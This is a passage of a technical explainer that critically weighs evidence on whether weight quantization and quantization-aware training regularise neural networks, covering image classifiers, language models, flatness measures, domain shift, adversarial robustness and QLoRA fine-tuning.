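5. Try several bit widths. A regulariser usually helps up to some strength and then starts to hurt, so test accuracy should peak somewhere between full precision and the lowest bit width.
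6. Replace the rounding with random noise of the same size.

For a bin width of 0.1, the simplest noise test adds a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to every full-precision weight, with a new draw at each step. If the noisy network improves as much as the quantized one, noise is enough to explain the gain, and a developer could get it without quantizing. However, real rounding error stays the same until the latent weight moves. A closer control shuffles the actual rounding errors among the weights of each layer, which keeps their sizes but breaks the link between each error and its weight.

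### Nearly 2,000 networks on CIFAR

The largest test of the claim is in *QGen*, the source of the CIFAR-10 losses given earlier. The 243 runs at each precision were combinations of optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, depth and width. AskariHemmat and colleagues trained as many again on CIFAR-100, which makes 1,944 networks at four precisions. Every network trained for 300 epochs (passes over the training data), so the comparison is fair in that respect. The quantized ones used LSQ, a common form of QAT that learns the bin width along with the weights. The averages for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were:

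| Precision | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.207 | 1.687 | 1.48 | 63.48% |
| 8 bits | 0.211 | 1.685 | 1.47 | 63.44% |
| 4 bits | 0.271 | 1.648 | 1.38 | 63.19% |
| 2 bits | 0.676 | 1.537 | 0.86 | 62.11% |

The gap between training and test loss shrinks by 0.62 when precision drops from 32 bits to 2. About 0.47 of that comes from a higher training loss and only 0.15 from a lower test loss, so three quarters of the apparent improvement in generalisation is due to a poorer fit to the training images.

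Test loss did fall, even though accuracy fell too, and the likely reason is a change in the network's confidence. The loss on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. A network that gives the correct class 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3, though both probably choose the wrong class. Networks that have nearly memorised their training set tend to be very confident even when they are wrong. If 2-bit rounding made them less confident, their average loss would fall without any more correct answers.

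Developers can get much the same effect from temperature scaling. They divide a network's output scores by a constant, chosen on held-out images, before turning the scores into probabilities. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. If the 2-bit networks still had a lower test loss after temperature scaling was applied to both groups, that would be stronger evidence that rounding had improved what they learned.

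The CIFAR-10 result has no such ambiguity, because the 2-bit networks' accuracy fell from 88.05% to 86.11% and their test loss rose. Average accuracy also falls at every step from 32 bits to 2 on both datasets. AskariHemmat and colleagues recommend tuning the bit width like any other regulariser, but if accuracy is the goal, these averages suggest not rounding at all.

Two features of the experiment should have made it easier for rounding to help. A third of the networks had no weight decay, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest training loss from each run, which rules out early stopping and favours the most overfitted version. The results are averages over all 243 settings, whereas a developer would use the best setting at each precision. The experiment had no random-noise control.

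### An earlier study with a peak at 8 bits

The same research group's earlier paper, *QReg*, did find a best bit width between the extremes. AskariHemmat and colleagues trained full-precision and quantized networks for 200 epochs with the same weight decay, then tested them on images altered in 19 ways. The average accuracies were:

| Network and dataset | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
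| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 79.17 | 83.94 | 84.07 | 82.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 49.43 | 51.76 | 53.05 | 50.40 |
| YOLOv5n, VOC (object detection) | 14.66 | 24.90 | 30.34 | 28.78 |

Eight bits scored best in all three rows, by up to 2.65 points over full precision. Noise on the weights is a hard way to explain a gain that large. Under min-max scaling, the typical 8-bit rounding error is only about 0.2% of the largest weight, and in *QGen* 8-bit rounding changed average CIFAR accuracy by no more than 0.04 points. *QReg* used altered test images, which may account for some of the difference. Some of its networks also had quantized activations with a learned upper limit, which could itself have a regularising effect.

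A better score could also be due to luck. Averaging over 19 kinds of altered image does not remove this luck the way averaging over training runs would, because a network that happened to turn out well would do well on most of the 19 kinds.

The paper also reports that neither the quantized nor the full-precision networks reached good accuracy without weight decay, so rounding was at best an addition to an ordinary regulariser. In its plots of validation loss during training for YOLOv5n, a small object detector, the full-precision version overfitted heavily and the quantized versions much less. The obvious check is whether the quantized versions still win with early stopping, when each network is taken at the point where its validation loss was lowest.

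### The ImageNet gains in QGen

*QGen* also reports large gains at 8 bits on ImageNet, for two vision transformers (DeiT-T and Swin-T) and a convolutional network (ResNet-18).

| Network | Precision | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 32 bits | 1.38 | 2.48 | 71.38% |
| DeiT-T | 8 bits | 0.99 | 1.98 | 75.54% |
| Swin-T | 32 bits | 0.516 | 1.48 | 80.96% |
| Swin-T | 8 bits | 0.756 | 1.56 | 82.48% |
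| ResNet-18 | 32 bits | 1.18 | 2.23 | 71.49% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 bits | 1.28 | 2.10 | 73.32% |

These gains can't count as evidence for regularisation because the quantized ResNets had extra training. According to the appendix, the full-precision ResNets used pretrained weights from the PyTorch website, and the quantized ResNets started from those weights and trained for another 120 epochs. AskariHemmat and colleagues give this set-up for their sharpness and corrupted-image tests and describe no other for ResNets on ImageNet. ResNet-18's gain of 1.8 points could therefore come from the extra training, from rounding or from both. Separating the two effects would require training the same PyTorch weights for the same 120 epochs without rounding.

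The ResNet-18 figures have another problem. At all four precisions, the network is more accurate on test images than on training images, yet its test loss is far higher than its training loss. That is hard to explain if the accuracies and losses come from the same evaluation.

The 8-bit version of DeiT-T fits the training data better than the original, with a loss of 0.99 instead of 1.38. Noise on the weights should make that fit worse, so longer training or a good teacher would explain the improvement more easily. AskariHemmat and colleagues report quantizing the transformers with a method similar to VVTQ, which usually starts from full-precision weights and adds a strong teacher. In tests of VVTQ itself, 4-bit DeiT-T was more accurate than the full-precision model it started from when trained with a strong teacher, but less accurate when trained without one.

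Quantized vision transformers are commonly trained with the full-precision model as both the starting point and the teacher. *Oscillation-free Quantization for Low-bit Vision Transformers* (2023) does this for 300 epochs. This is a sensible way to make a good quantized model, but comparing its score with the original's doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because the extra training and the teacher can also affect the score.

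For Swin-T, the gap between training and test loss fell from 0.96 to 0.80, but only because the training loss rose by 0.24 while the test loss rose by 0.08. Accuracy still improved by 1.5 points. Distillation from a teacher could explain this combination, because a student trained to match a teacher's spread-out probabilities tends to be less confident, which can raise its loss even when it gets more answers right.

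### What equal training shows

QAT can do much better than PTQ without regularising anything. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a loss function of two weights, x and y:

½(x + u)² + (μ/2) × max(|y| − r, 0)²

Here u, μ and r are constants. The loss doesn't depend on y while y lies between −r and r, but it rises steeply outside that range if μ is large. Suppose r is 0.7, the grid is the whole numbers, and ordinary training has left y at 0.6. PTQ rounds y to 1, which is outside the flat region. Further full-precision training can't help, because the gradient for y is zero at 0.6. QAT computes the gradient at 1, where it equals 0.3μ, which pushes the latent weight down. Once the latent weight is below 0.5, y rounds to 0 and its part of the loss is zero.

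In this example, QAT repairs the damage from rounding, but the loss from y only returns to its value before rounding. QAT can therefore beat PTQ by a large margin without beating the original network.

*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) compares QAT networks with full-precision networks, including one given the same amount of extra training. QAT networks from three seeds tolerated weight noise of 0.21 to 0.24 on the paper's scale, while the full-precision networks tolerated about 0.14. So QAT can make a network less sensitive to changes in its weights, as the noise argument predicts. This result does not establish whether less sensitive networks also make fewer mistakes on new data.

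### Small gains and the choice of baseline

Claims that quantized networks beat full-precision ones still appear. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) reports a 4-bit ResNet-18 that scored 75.84% on CIFAR-100, 0.44 points above the full-precision baseline. The test set has 10,000 images, so the lead is 44 images. Suppose there are 1,500 images that only one of the two networks classifies correctly. If either network is equally likely to be the correct one on each of these, one of them will lead by 44 images or more about a quarter of the time. Variation between training runs, which this calculation leaves out, makes a chance lead of that size more likely.

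The winning method also adds a regulariser that penalises sharp curvature in the loss. Plain LSQ scored 0.54 points lower than this method, slightly below full precision. The result is therefore a reason to try the regulariser, preferably on the full-precision network as well.

Full-precision baselines also differ a good deal from paper to paper. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) compares several methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, each with its own full-precision score. Two of the seven 4-bit results beat their baselines, by 0.1 and 0.24 points, and none of the six 3-bit results did. The full-precision scores range from 91.56% to 93.54%, a spread about eight times the larger gain. One of the two 4-bit networks that beat their baselines scored 91.7%, almost two points below the best full-precision network.

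With enough comparisons, the quantized network will score higher in a few by chance. *Smaller Models, Better Generalization* (Sharma, Dubey and colleagues, 2019) reported that accuracy generally improved with quantization. In its main CIFAR-10 results, however, accuracy fell after quantization in 14 of the 19 combinations of network and regulariser, stayed the same in three and rose in two. The larger rise, from 74% to 79%, was for a network whose original score was among the lowest for its type.

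### Language models

Nargund and Shukla (2026) argue in *TernaryLM* that ternary weights regularise language models. They trained a transformer with 132 million parameters on children's stories, once with ternary weights and once with 32-bit weights, keeping the data, architecture and training settings the same. The ratio of validation to training perplexity was much lower with ternary weights, which they take as evidence that ternary weights prevent overfitting.

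| Weights | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8.1 | 28.25 | 3.51 |
| Ternary | 55.7 | 58.42 | 1.05 |

On new stories, the ternary model's perplexity was more than twice the 32-bit model's. The ternary model even predicted its training text worse than the 32-bit model predicted text it had never seen. A model can have similar perplexity on training and new text without having learned anything. If it gives all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, its perplexity is 30,522 on both, so the ratio between them is exactly 1.

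The 32-bit model overfit. It trained for 15 passes over only 12.9 million tokens, with a very small weight decay of 0.00001. The ternary model lost even to this baseline, which stronger weight decay or early stopping would probably have improved. More seeds are unlikely to change that result, since the ternary model's perplexity varied by only 0.17 between two seeds in shorter runs.

Part of the poor fit may be due to slow training. *WinQ* (2026) reports that during QAT the weights of language models tend to get stuck in flat regions near saddle points, especially at lower precision. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, although the loss can still fall in some directions. A network that stalls there can have a small generalisation gap because it hasn't learned much yet. The paper's remedy, which partly resets the weights and injects noise, speeds up QAT and improves the quantized model.

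Rounding to 8 bits does little harm to language models, but it doesn't reliably improve them. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) compares 8-bit floating-point training with BF16 training at equal compute. The 8-bit runs used measures against instability, such as rounding only in the forward pass. Their validation losses ranged from 0.027 below the BF16 baseline to 0.036 above it, and most were slightly above.

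If rounding were preventing overfitting, the gains should be largest for models with little training data for their size. But the largest gains were at about 87 and 103 training tokens per parameter, and one of the 8-bit variants also had the largest loss increase at 103. At about three tokens per parameter, no variant's loss differed from BF16's by more than 0.01. This pattern looks more like variation between runs than regularisation.

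### When rounding regularises and when it only fits worse

Rounding can act as a useful regulariser when the full-precision network overfits. This happens mostly when a large network makes many passes over a small dataset and little else regularises it, as in BinaryConnect's CIFAR-10 test and *QReg*'s object detector. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can create similar conditions, and *QT-DoG* (Javed, Le and Salzmann, 2025) deliberately uses rounding to limit overfitting when the test data come from a different source from the training data. The rounding also has to be moderate. In *QReg*, 8 bits helped all three networks, 4 bits helped two, and 2 bits made all three worse.

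Even under these conditions, a developer who only wants better accuracy should try weight decay, augmentation and early stopping first. They are easier to adjust than the bit width, and they don't limit what values the weights can take. Mild regularisation is a useful side effect of quantization if the model has to be small anyway.

The training loss often shows which explanation is plausible, even when a paper lacks the right controls. If the quantized network has a higher training loss than the full-precision one but a lower test error, rounding may be regularising it, provided both had the same training. If its training loss and test error are both higher, as with TernaryLM and the 2-bit CIFAR-10 networks, the quantized network fits worse, however small its generalisation gap. If its training loss is lower, as with DeiT-T, it probably had longer training or a better teacher.

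## Flat minima, shifted data and adversarial inputs

If the noise argument is right, QAT should end in a flat minimum, a solution whose loss changes little when its weights are slightly disturbed. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to do better on new data, particularly data unlike the training set. Experiments have produced conflicting results on both points. Whether QAT leads to flatter minima depends partly on how flatness is measured, and a network that tolerates changes to its weights may still be sensitive to changes in its inputs.

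### How researchers measure flatness

One method adds random noise to a trained network's weights and increases it until performance drops past a set limit. AskariHemmat and colleagues turn the result into a score, where lower means flatter:

√((‖w‖² / 4σ² + c) / m)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, σ is the largest noise the network tolerates, m is the number of training examples, and c is a term too small to matter for large networks. This raw measure adds noise of the same size to every weight. A size-aware measure, with a different formula, makes the noise proportional to each weight, so a weight of 1 gets ten times as much as a weight of 0.1. For the vision transformer DeiT-T on ImageNet, the scores were:

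| Precision | Raw measure | Size-aware measure |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 8.1 | 18.2 |
| 8 bits | 27.4 | 17.6 |
| 4 bits | 34.0 | 16.1 |
| 2 bits | 171.2 | 19.0 |

The 8-bit network is much sharper than the original by the raw measure. The formula implies that the original tolerates noise of about 13% of a typical weight, and the 8-bit network only about 4%. However, the 8-bit network is slightly flatter by the size-aware measure. Searching for the most harmful disturbance, instead of averaging over random ones, also reverses the raw result, with the score falling from 6.8 for the original to 5.1 at 8 bits.

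The same disagreement appears across all 11 networks in the paper, each tested at 8, 4 and 2 bits. With random noise, the quantized network is sharper than the original by the raw measure in 20 of 33 comparisons, but flatter by the size-aware measure in 31. AskariHemmat and colleagues rely on the size-aware measure because earlier large-scale tests found that such measures track generalisation better. They suspect that two previous papers ignored the size of the weights and so assumed that quantization makes minima sharper. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, for example, ‖w‖ is 415 at full precision and between 78 and 85 after QAT.

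These ImageNet comparisons have the same weakness as the paper's accuracy gains, because the quantized ResNets were trained for 120 extra epochs. The equal-training test in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* is better evidence that QAT makes a network more tolerant of noise in its weights.

### Rescaling can make any minimum look sharp

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). In the earlier two-weight model ŷ = a·b·x, the pairs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) make identical predictions. Adding an error of 0.01 to b changes the first pair's product to 1.01 and the second's to 2. The second pair therefore looks far sharper, although it generalises equally well.

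The same trick works in many real networks. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Larger factors can make a minimum look as sharp as desired without changing any prediction. A raw measure of flatness therefore can't explain by itself why one network generalises better than another.

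Proportional noise avoids this problem in the example, because a 1% error in b changes both products to 1.01. The size-aware score of AskariHemmat and colleagues doesn't avoid it completely, because it also compares each weight's movement during training with the typical weight in the whole network. If both weights started near zero, (100, 0.01) would score as sharper than (1, 1).

Rounding behaves more like proportional noise when each layer has its own scale, because the bin width then varies with the size of the layer's weights. The size-aware measure is therefore the better guide to how well a network will tolerate rounding, though not necessarily to how well it will handle new data.

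### The basin account

In Li and colleagues' explanation of QAT, flatness matters for rounding itself. They picture full-precision training as movement along the floor of a valley. The valley's lowest line runs through a basin where the loss hardly changes, with steep walls on either side. Their simplest example is the two-weight loss from the earlier comparison of QAT with PTQ. The weight x is the position along the valley, y is the position across it, r is the half-width of the basin, and μ sets the steepness of the walls.

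For example, full-precision training might leave y at 0.28 in a basin with a half-width of 0.3 and a steepness of μ = 100. On a grid with values 0.5 apart, the nearest value is 0.5, which is 0.2 beyond the edge of the basin, so rounding adds (μ/2) × 0.2² = 2 to the loss. More full-precision training would not move y, because the gradient across the valley is zero at 0.28.

QAT computes the gradient at the rounded value of 0.5, where it is 100 × 0.2 = 20, so one step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the latent weight from 0.28 to 0.08. The weight now rounds to 0, which is inside the basin, and the extra loss disappears.

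Li and colleagues proved that QAT brings the rounded weights back into the basin in a finite number of steps if the basin is wide enough compared with the rounding error. For a loss of this form, the half-width must be more than twice the largest rounding error. The example doesn't meet that condition, since the largest error is 0.25, but QAT succeeds anyway. Lower bit widths make the grid coarser, and eventually the proof no longer guarantees recovery.

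The basin can also cause errors in more careful PTQ methods. Many of them use the curvature of the loss at the original weights to estimate how much rounding will increase the loss. Inside the basin there is no curvature across the valley, so the estimated increase from moving the weights in that direction is zero.

Suppose the valley floor runs at 30 degrees to the x-axis through the point (1, 0), with a half-width of 0.5 and a steepness of 100. Full-precision training has reached the lowest point on the centre line, which is 0.3 back from (1, 0), and the grid values for each weight are −1, 0 and 1. Rounding each weight to the nearest grid value gives (1, 0), where the loss is 0.045. A curvature-based method chooses (0, 1) instead, because it estimates the loss there as only 0.002. The actual loss is about 37.5, because (0, 1) is far up the valley wall. Li and colleagues use this kind of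 example as a simplified model of methods such as GPTQ, but it leaves out the safeguards those methods include.

They also ran the fair test described earlier, comparing QAT with the same amount of extra full-precision training followed by PTQ. For two ResNets on CIFAR-10, QAT replaced the last 20 of 200 epochs, and results were averaged over five runs. The PTQ method was AdaRound, which learns whether to round each weight up or down, and QAT used the grid AdaRound had chosen. For DeiT-T on ImageNet, QAT ran for 10 epochs and the PTQ method was GPTQ.

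| Network and weight precision | QAT | Full-precision training, then PTQ | Original before the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 87.92% | 84.51% | 91.96% |
| ResNet-20, 3 bits | 91.19% | 91.08% | 91.96% |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 91.75% | 91.87% | 91.96% |
| ResNet-56, 2 bits | 90.50% | 89.07% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-56, 3 bits | 92.80% | 93.04% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-56, 4 bits | 93.42% | 93.46% | 93.50% |
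| DeiT-T, 3 bits | 66.60% | 56.73% | 72.14% |

QAT has a clear advantage at 2 bits for the ResNets and at 3 bits for DeiT-T, though the DeiT-T comparison network comes from a single run. The ResNet results are about equal at 3 and 4 bits, which fits the basin account because a fine grid has points inside the basin wherever training ends. No quantized network in the table beat its original, so the results show that QAT repairs damage from rounding but give no evidence that it improves generalisation.

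The result was less clear for a language model with 213 million parameters. Li and colleagues rounded its weights to FP4 using either GPTQ or QAT, then measured the loss along a straight line from the original weights to each rounded version. The loss rose all the way along the line to the GPTQ version, but it first fell below the original model's loss on the line to the QAT version. QAT had also trained the model for 3,000 more steps, which could explain the dip, and the experiment used only one seed.

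### Flat regions where training has stalled

The saddle points reported in *WinQ* are a reason to be suspicious of flatness in very low-bit networks. The paper measures the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian, which describe the loss's curvature in different directions. The loss curves upwards where an eigenvalue is positive and downwards where it is negative, so a true minimum has no negative eigenvalues. During QAT of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, the transformer layers had similar numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, which is typical of a saddle point.

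| Weight precision | Eigenvalues near zero after 80,000 steps | Largest eigenvalue (absolute) | Perplexity after QAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 41% | 6 | 10.9 |
| 2 bits | 55% | 2 | 12.5 |
| 1 bit | 63% | below 1 | 16.9 |

The original model had a perplexity of 9.6, so the flattest networks were also the worst. Flatness here seems to come from stalled training. Eigenvalues depend on the scale of the weights, so differences in weight size could explain some of the change in their magnitude, but not the negative eigenvalues, because rescaling weights never turns upward curvature into downward curvature.

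The remedy in *WinQ* makes the loss surface more curved. At intervals it moves the latent weights partway towards their rounded values, and it adds random noise to them at every step. In a 2-bit model, moving the weights 40% of the way raised the largest eigenvalue by 84%. The full method reduced the 1-bit model's perplexity from 16.9 to 15.3. Perplexity was 16.0 without the noise and 18.5 with four times the best amount.

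*WinQ* also lowered the training loss, so this benefit differs from the one in the noise argument. The noise and the resets helped the optimizer leave a flat region rather than preventing overfitting.

### Distorted images

AskariHemmat and colleagues tested whether quantized networks cope better with distorted images. They used 15 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Their measure was the loss on distorted test images minus the loss on undistorted training images. With the strongest Gaussian noise, the ImageNet networks had these gaps:

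| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.65 | 5.62 | 6.12 | 6.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.13 | 5.00 | 5.34 | 7.83 |
| MobileNet V2 | 7.00 | 5.82 | 6.42 | 7.12 |

The 8-bit version had the smallest gap in every row, but 120 epochs of extra training could have contributed. The improvement also depended on the distortion, and for ResNet-18 with the strongest defocus blur, the gap fell only from 3.98 to 3.92. As in the earlier CIFAR-100 results, a lower loss may only mean that the network was less confident in its mistakes.

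The 8-bit version of MobileNet-V1 on CIFAR-100 had one of the smallest gaps in the paper, almost certainly because the network was broken. Its gap was 0.022 to 0.025 for all 15 distortions, while the full-precision gap ranged from 1.9 to 5.8. A working classifier should have a higher loss on blurred images than on slightly brightened ones. Near-identical losses across all the distortions suggest that the network's output hardly depended on the image.

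### Unfamiliar kinds of images

In domain generalisation experiments, the test data differs from the training data by more than distortion. The PACS dataset, for example, contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train a network on three of these domains and test it on the fourth.

Javed and colleagues argue that QAT helps here because it leads to flatter minima. Their method, QT-DoG, rounds only the weights. In their experiments, it raised accuracy on the unseen domain and made that accuracy steadier during training. They also combined several quantized networks into an ensemble that beat larger competitors. The ensemble makes good use of the memory that quantization saves, but combining networks usually helps at full precision too, so its score isn't evidence that rounding improves generalisation. Javed and colleagues acknowledge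 that flatter minima don't always do better on new domains.

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a full-precision ResNet-50 on the source domains, then applied LSQ, the form of QAT that learns the bin width, to both weights and activations. They averaged the results over two seeds.

| Dataset and precision | Seen domains, original | Seen domains, QAT | Unseen domains, original | Unseen domains, QAT |
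|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, W8A8 | 62.04% | 60.97% | 40.95% | 39.10% |
| DomainNet, W4A4 | 62.04% | 60.95% | 40.95% | 39.14% |
| PACS, W4A4 | 96.42% | 80.44% | 85.29% | 57.40% |
| OfficeHome, W3A3 | 78.44% | 59.58% | 60.31% | 38.15% |

Accuracy fell everywhere, and by more points on the unseen domains than on the seen ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute the conflict with QT-DoG's results to pretraining. QT-DoG started from a network trained on labelled ImageNet images, which may already have taught it about the supposedly unseen domains. Their own network was pretrained without labels. When they switched to the network trained with labels, the 4-bit accuracy on the art paintings in PACS rose from 51.07% to 76.51%.

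That result shows how much the starting network matters. Determining whether rounding itself helps or harms would require comparing the result with the full-precision accuracy of a network with the same ImageNet pretraining. The two methods also round different parts of the network, since QT-DoG does not round the activations.

On DomainNet, accuracy on unseen domains fell by the same amount at 4 bits and 8 bits, even though the bins are much narrower at 8 bits. If rounding error were the main cause, the 8-bit network should have lost less accuracy. The additional training on the source domains may have caused much of the drop, and Jiang and colleagues could check this by repeating that training without rounding.

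Jiang and colleagues also added an explicit flatness objective to QAT. If QAT already found flat enough minima, this should have made little difference. On DomainNet at 8 bits, it raised accuracy on unseen domains from 39.10% to 41.10%, but on PACS at 4 bits it lowered accuracy from 57.40% to 55.66%. They found that improving accuracy and improving flatness required changing the learned bin widths in opposite directions. Their method, FQAT, temporarily ignores the accuracy gradient for some of the bin widths, and it reached 41.27% on DomainNet and 59.42% on PACS.

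The first of these scores is 0.32 points above the full-precision baseline of 40.95%, but the baseline had neither the extra training nor the preference for flatness, so the lead can't be attributed to rounding. An earlier paper from the same group, *GAQAT*, had similar limits. In it, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) reported 40.74% at 4 bits on DomainNet, nearly matching full precision, but they trained the full-precision network for 15,000 steps and gave the quantized one 50,000 more. They also used data from the test domains to choose which version of each network to report, which makes the scores optimistic.

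A quantized network can also adapt after deployment. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) presents QuAR, which recalibrates a quantized network on the shifted images it receives. With 6-bit weights and activations, QuAR raised the accuracy of three vision transformers by 6.0 to 6.6 points, but raised a ResNet-50's by only 1.3. The baseline was the same quantized networks without adaptation, so these gains don't measure how much of the original error came from rounding.

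### Vision-language models

The broadest study of quantization and reliability covers vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models with eight PTQ methods and eight QAT methods, each using only 1,000 captioned images. In some tests they quantized only the part of the model that processes images, and in others they also quantized the part that processes text.

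A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Calibration improved in nearly 40% of 20,160 tests with 8-bit weights and activations, and both calibration and accuracy improved in 8.5%.

Rounding the text part after training (PTQ) increased the calibration error by 98%, whereas QAT reduced it by an average of 5% across the models. Any improvement after PTQ must come from rounding the finished model, but improvements after QAT could also come from fine-tuning on the 1,000 captioned images.

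After PTQ, models whose image features stayed closer to the original's tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. After QAT there was almost no relationship. Among the models that beat their originals, those whose features moved further away tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.32. These correlations are weak, but they fit the idea that QAT finds a different solution while PTQ approximates the original one.

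Bouguerra and colleagues got their best calibration by adjusting a single number that sets how confident the model is, a form of the temperature scaling described earlier. Fully quantized models then had an average calibration error of 1.1%, against 6.9% for the original models. The original models kept their old setting, so this comparison mainly shows the benefit of the adjustment, which would probably have helped them too.

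Reliability also includes detecting inputs that belong to none of a model's classes. In the vision-language study, performance on this task had a correlation of 0.994 with classification accuracy. A few 8-bit versions did slightly better than their originals. In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) found clear losses in ordinary vision transformers at 4 bits. The detection score fell by 9.5% and 12.0% for two types of model pretrained on the standard ImageNet dataset, and by 15.0% and 19.2% for versions pretrained on a much larger ImageNet collection.

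Bouguerra and colleagues found the most consistent improvement on artificially distorted images, where accuracy rose by a relative 8.9% on average. Accuracy fell slightly on natural changes, such as drawings and unusually difficult photos. Both results cover only quantized models that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images, so they don't describe quantization in general.

Their explanation is that rounding acts as a filter. A model represents an image as many features, some of which vary strongly from image to image and some only weakly. With a bin width of 0.1, the typical rounding error is about 0.03, which hardly affects a feature that varies by about 1 but obscures one that varies by 0.03. The weak features carry fine detail, along with much of the noise in a distorted image. Losing them can help when the detail is misleading and hurt when a model needs it, for instance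 to recognise an animal in a sketch.

This filtering may also make models rely more on misleading cues. Bouguerra and colleagues used photos of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds and measured the relative drop in accuracy between the two. The table gives the increase in that drop after quantization, in percentage points.

| Method | W8A8 | W6A8 | W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple PTQ | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
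| QAT | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| QAT with rotation | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Rotation mixes the activations before rounding, which spreads out very large values that would otherwise widen the bins for all the others. It removed the problem at 8 and 6 bits but not at 4. A developer who tested only on noisy images would see quantization as an improvement and miss the problem.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Good results on random noise are a poor guide to how a model will handle such inputs. For example, suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every input changes by 0.01. If each input moves up or down at random, the output typically moves by about 0.01. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every change pushes the output the same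 way, the output moves by 1.

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017), Angus Galloway and colleagues reported that networks with binary weights and activations resisted some adversarial attacks better than full-precision networks and did about as well against others. They also warned that some binary networks were less robust than they appeared.

Many attacks use the gradient of the loss to find the most harmful changes to an input. Binary networks can produce very large output scores, which makes this gradient almost vanish. If the correct class leads another by 50 points, the other class gets a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and a small change to the input barely affects the loss. The attack then fails because the gradient gives it no useful direction, even though a harmful change may exist. Rounding the activations causes a similar problem, since the true derivative of the rounding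 step is zero almost everywhere.

In 2020, Kartik Gupta and Thalaiyasingam Ajanthan found that their attacks on quantized image classifiers succeeded almost every time once they corrected for vanishing gradients. Claims that quantized networks are robust therefore need tests with attacks designed for those networks.

Rounding activations can make an attack more effective. With a bin width of 0.1, a change from 0.51 to 0.53 disappears because both values round to 0.5. But a change from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the disturbance five times as large. Ji Lin and colleagues found in 2019 that this amplification can build up through the layers and make ordinary quantized networks more vulnerable than their originals. They reduced the problem by training networks so that disturbances don't grow from layer to layer.

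Transformers often run with rounded weights and 16-bit activations. The weights stay fixed during an attack, so the gradient with respect to the input remains informative, and there is little reason to expect the false protection seen in binary networks. Results for transformers that process computer code are mixed. In 2025, Sen Fang and colleagues found that quantized code-writing models withstood adversarial tests better than their originals in about 52% of comparisons and worse in about 43%. The same year, Md Abdul Awal and colleagues found that compressed code models, including quantized ones, kept most of their ordinary accuracy but were considerably easier to fool.

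## When 4-bit weights help fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Tim Dettmers and colleagues designed the NF4 format for QLoRA, a fine-tuning method that rounds the pretrained weights to 4 bits, freezes them, and trains small added 16-bit matrices called adapters. Some researchers have found that models tuned this way beat their 16-bit counterparts, and they attribute the improvement to the rounding.

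### A fixed error and a trainable correction

Park and Lee (2026), in *BQ-LoRA*, give the calculation for one layer:

output = W_q x + (α/r) B A x

Here x is the layer's input, W_q holds the frozen 4-bit weights, and A and B are the adapter's two matrices. The rank r sets the adapter's size, and the constant α scales its effect. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the frozen matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the quantized model. LoRA, the older method, differs only in keeping the frozen weights at full precision.

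Unlike in QAT, the rounded weights are frozen, so the rounding error is the same at every step. The noise argument doesn't apply because this error never averages out. It distorts the base model in a way that the adapter can partly learn to undo.

The bit-counting argument doesn't apply either. The base model was fixed before anyone looked at the fine-tuning data, so only the adapter's bits count, and an adapter has the same number of bits on a 4-bit base as on a 16-bit one.

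### A gain of two test items

Yasuno (2026), in *Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents*, argues that 4-bit weights regularise fine-tuning. Yasuno fine-tuned a Japanese BERT model with 344 million parameters to identify, from a written description, which of ten causes had damaged a bridge. When two thirds of the examples were salt damage, 4-bit QLoRA scored 90.70%, 1.16 points below full-precision LoRA's 91.86%. On a more balanced dataset, QLoRA scored 85.90%, 2.57 points above LoRA's 83.33%.

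Yasuno's explanation is that limiting each weight to 16 values stops the model from memorising its training data, while imbalanced data needs the capacity that rounding removes. But QLoRA doesn't train the 4-bit weights, and nearly all the learning happens in the adapters, which are stored in 16 bits.

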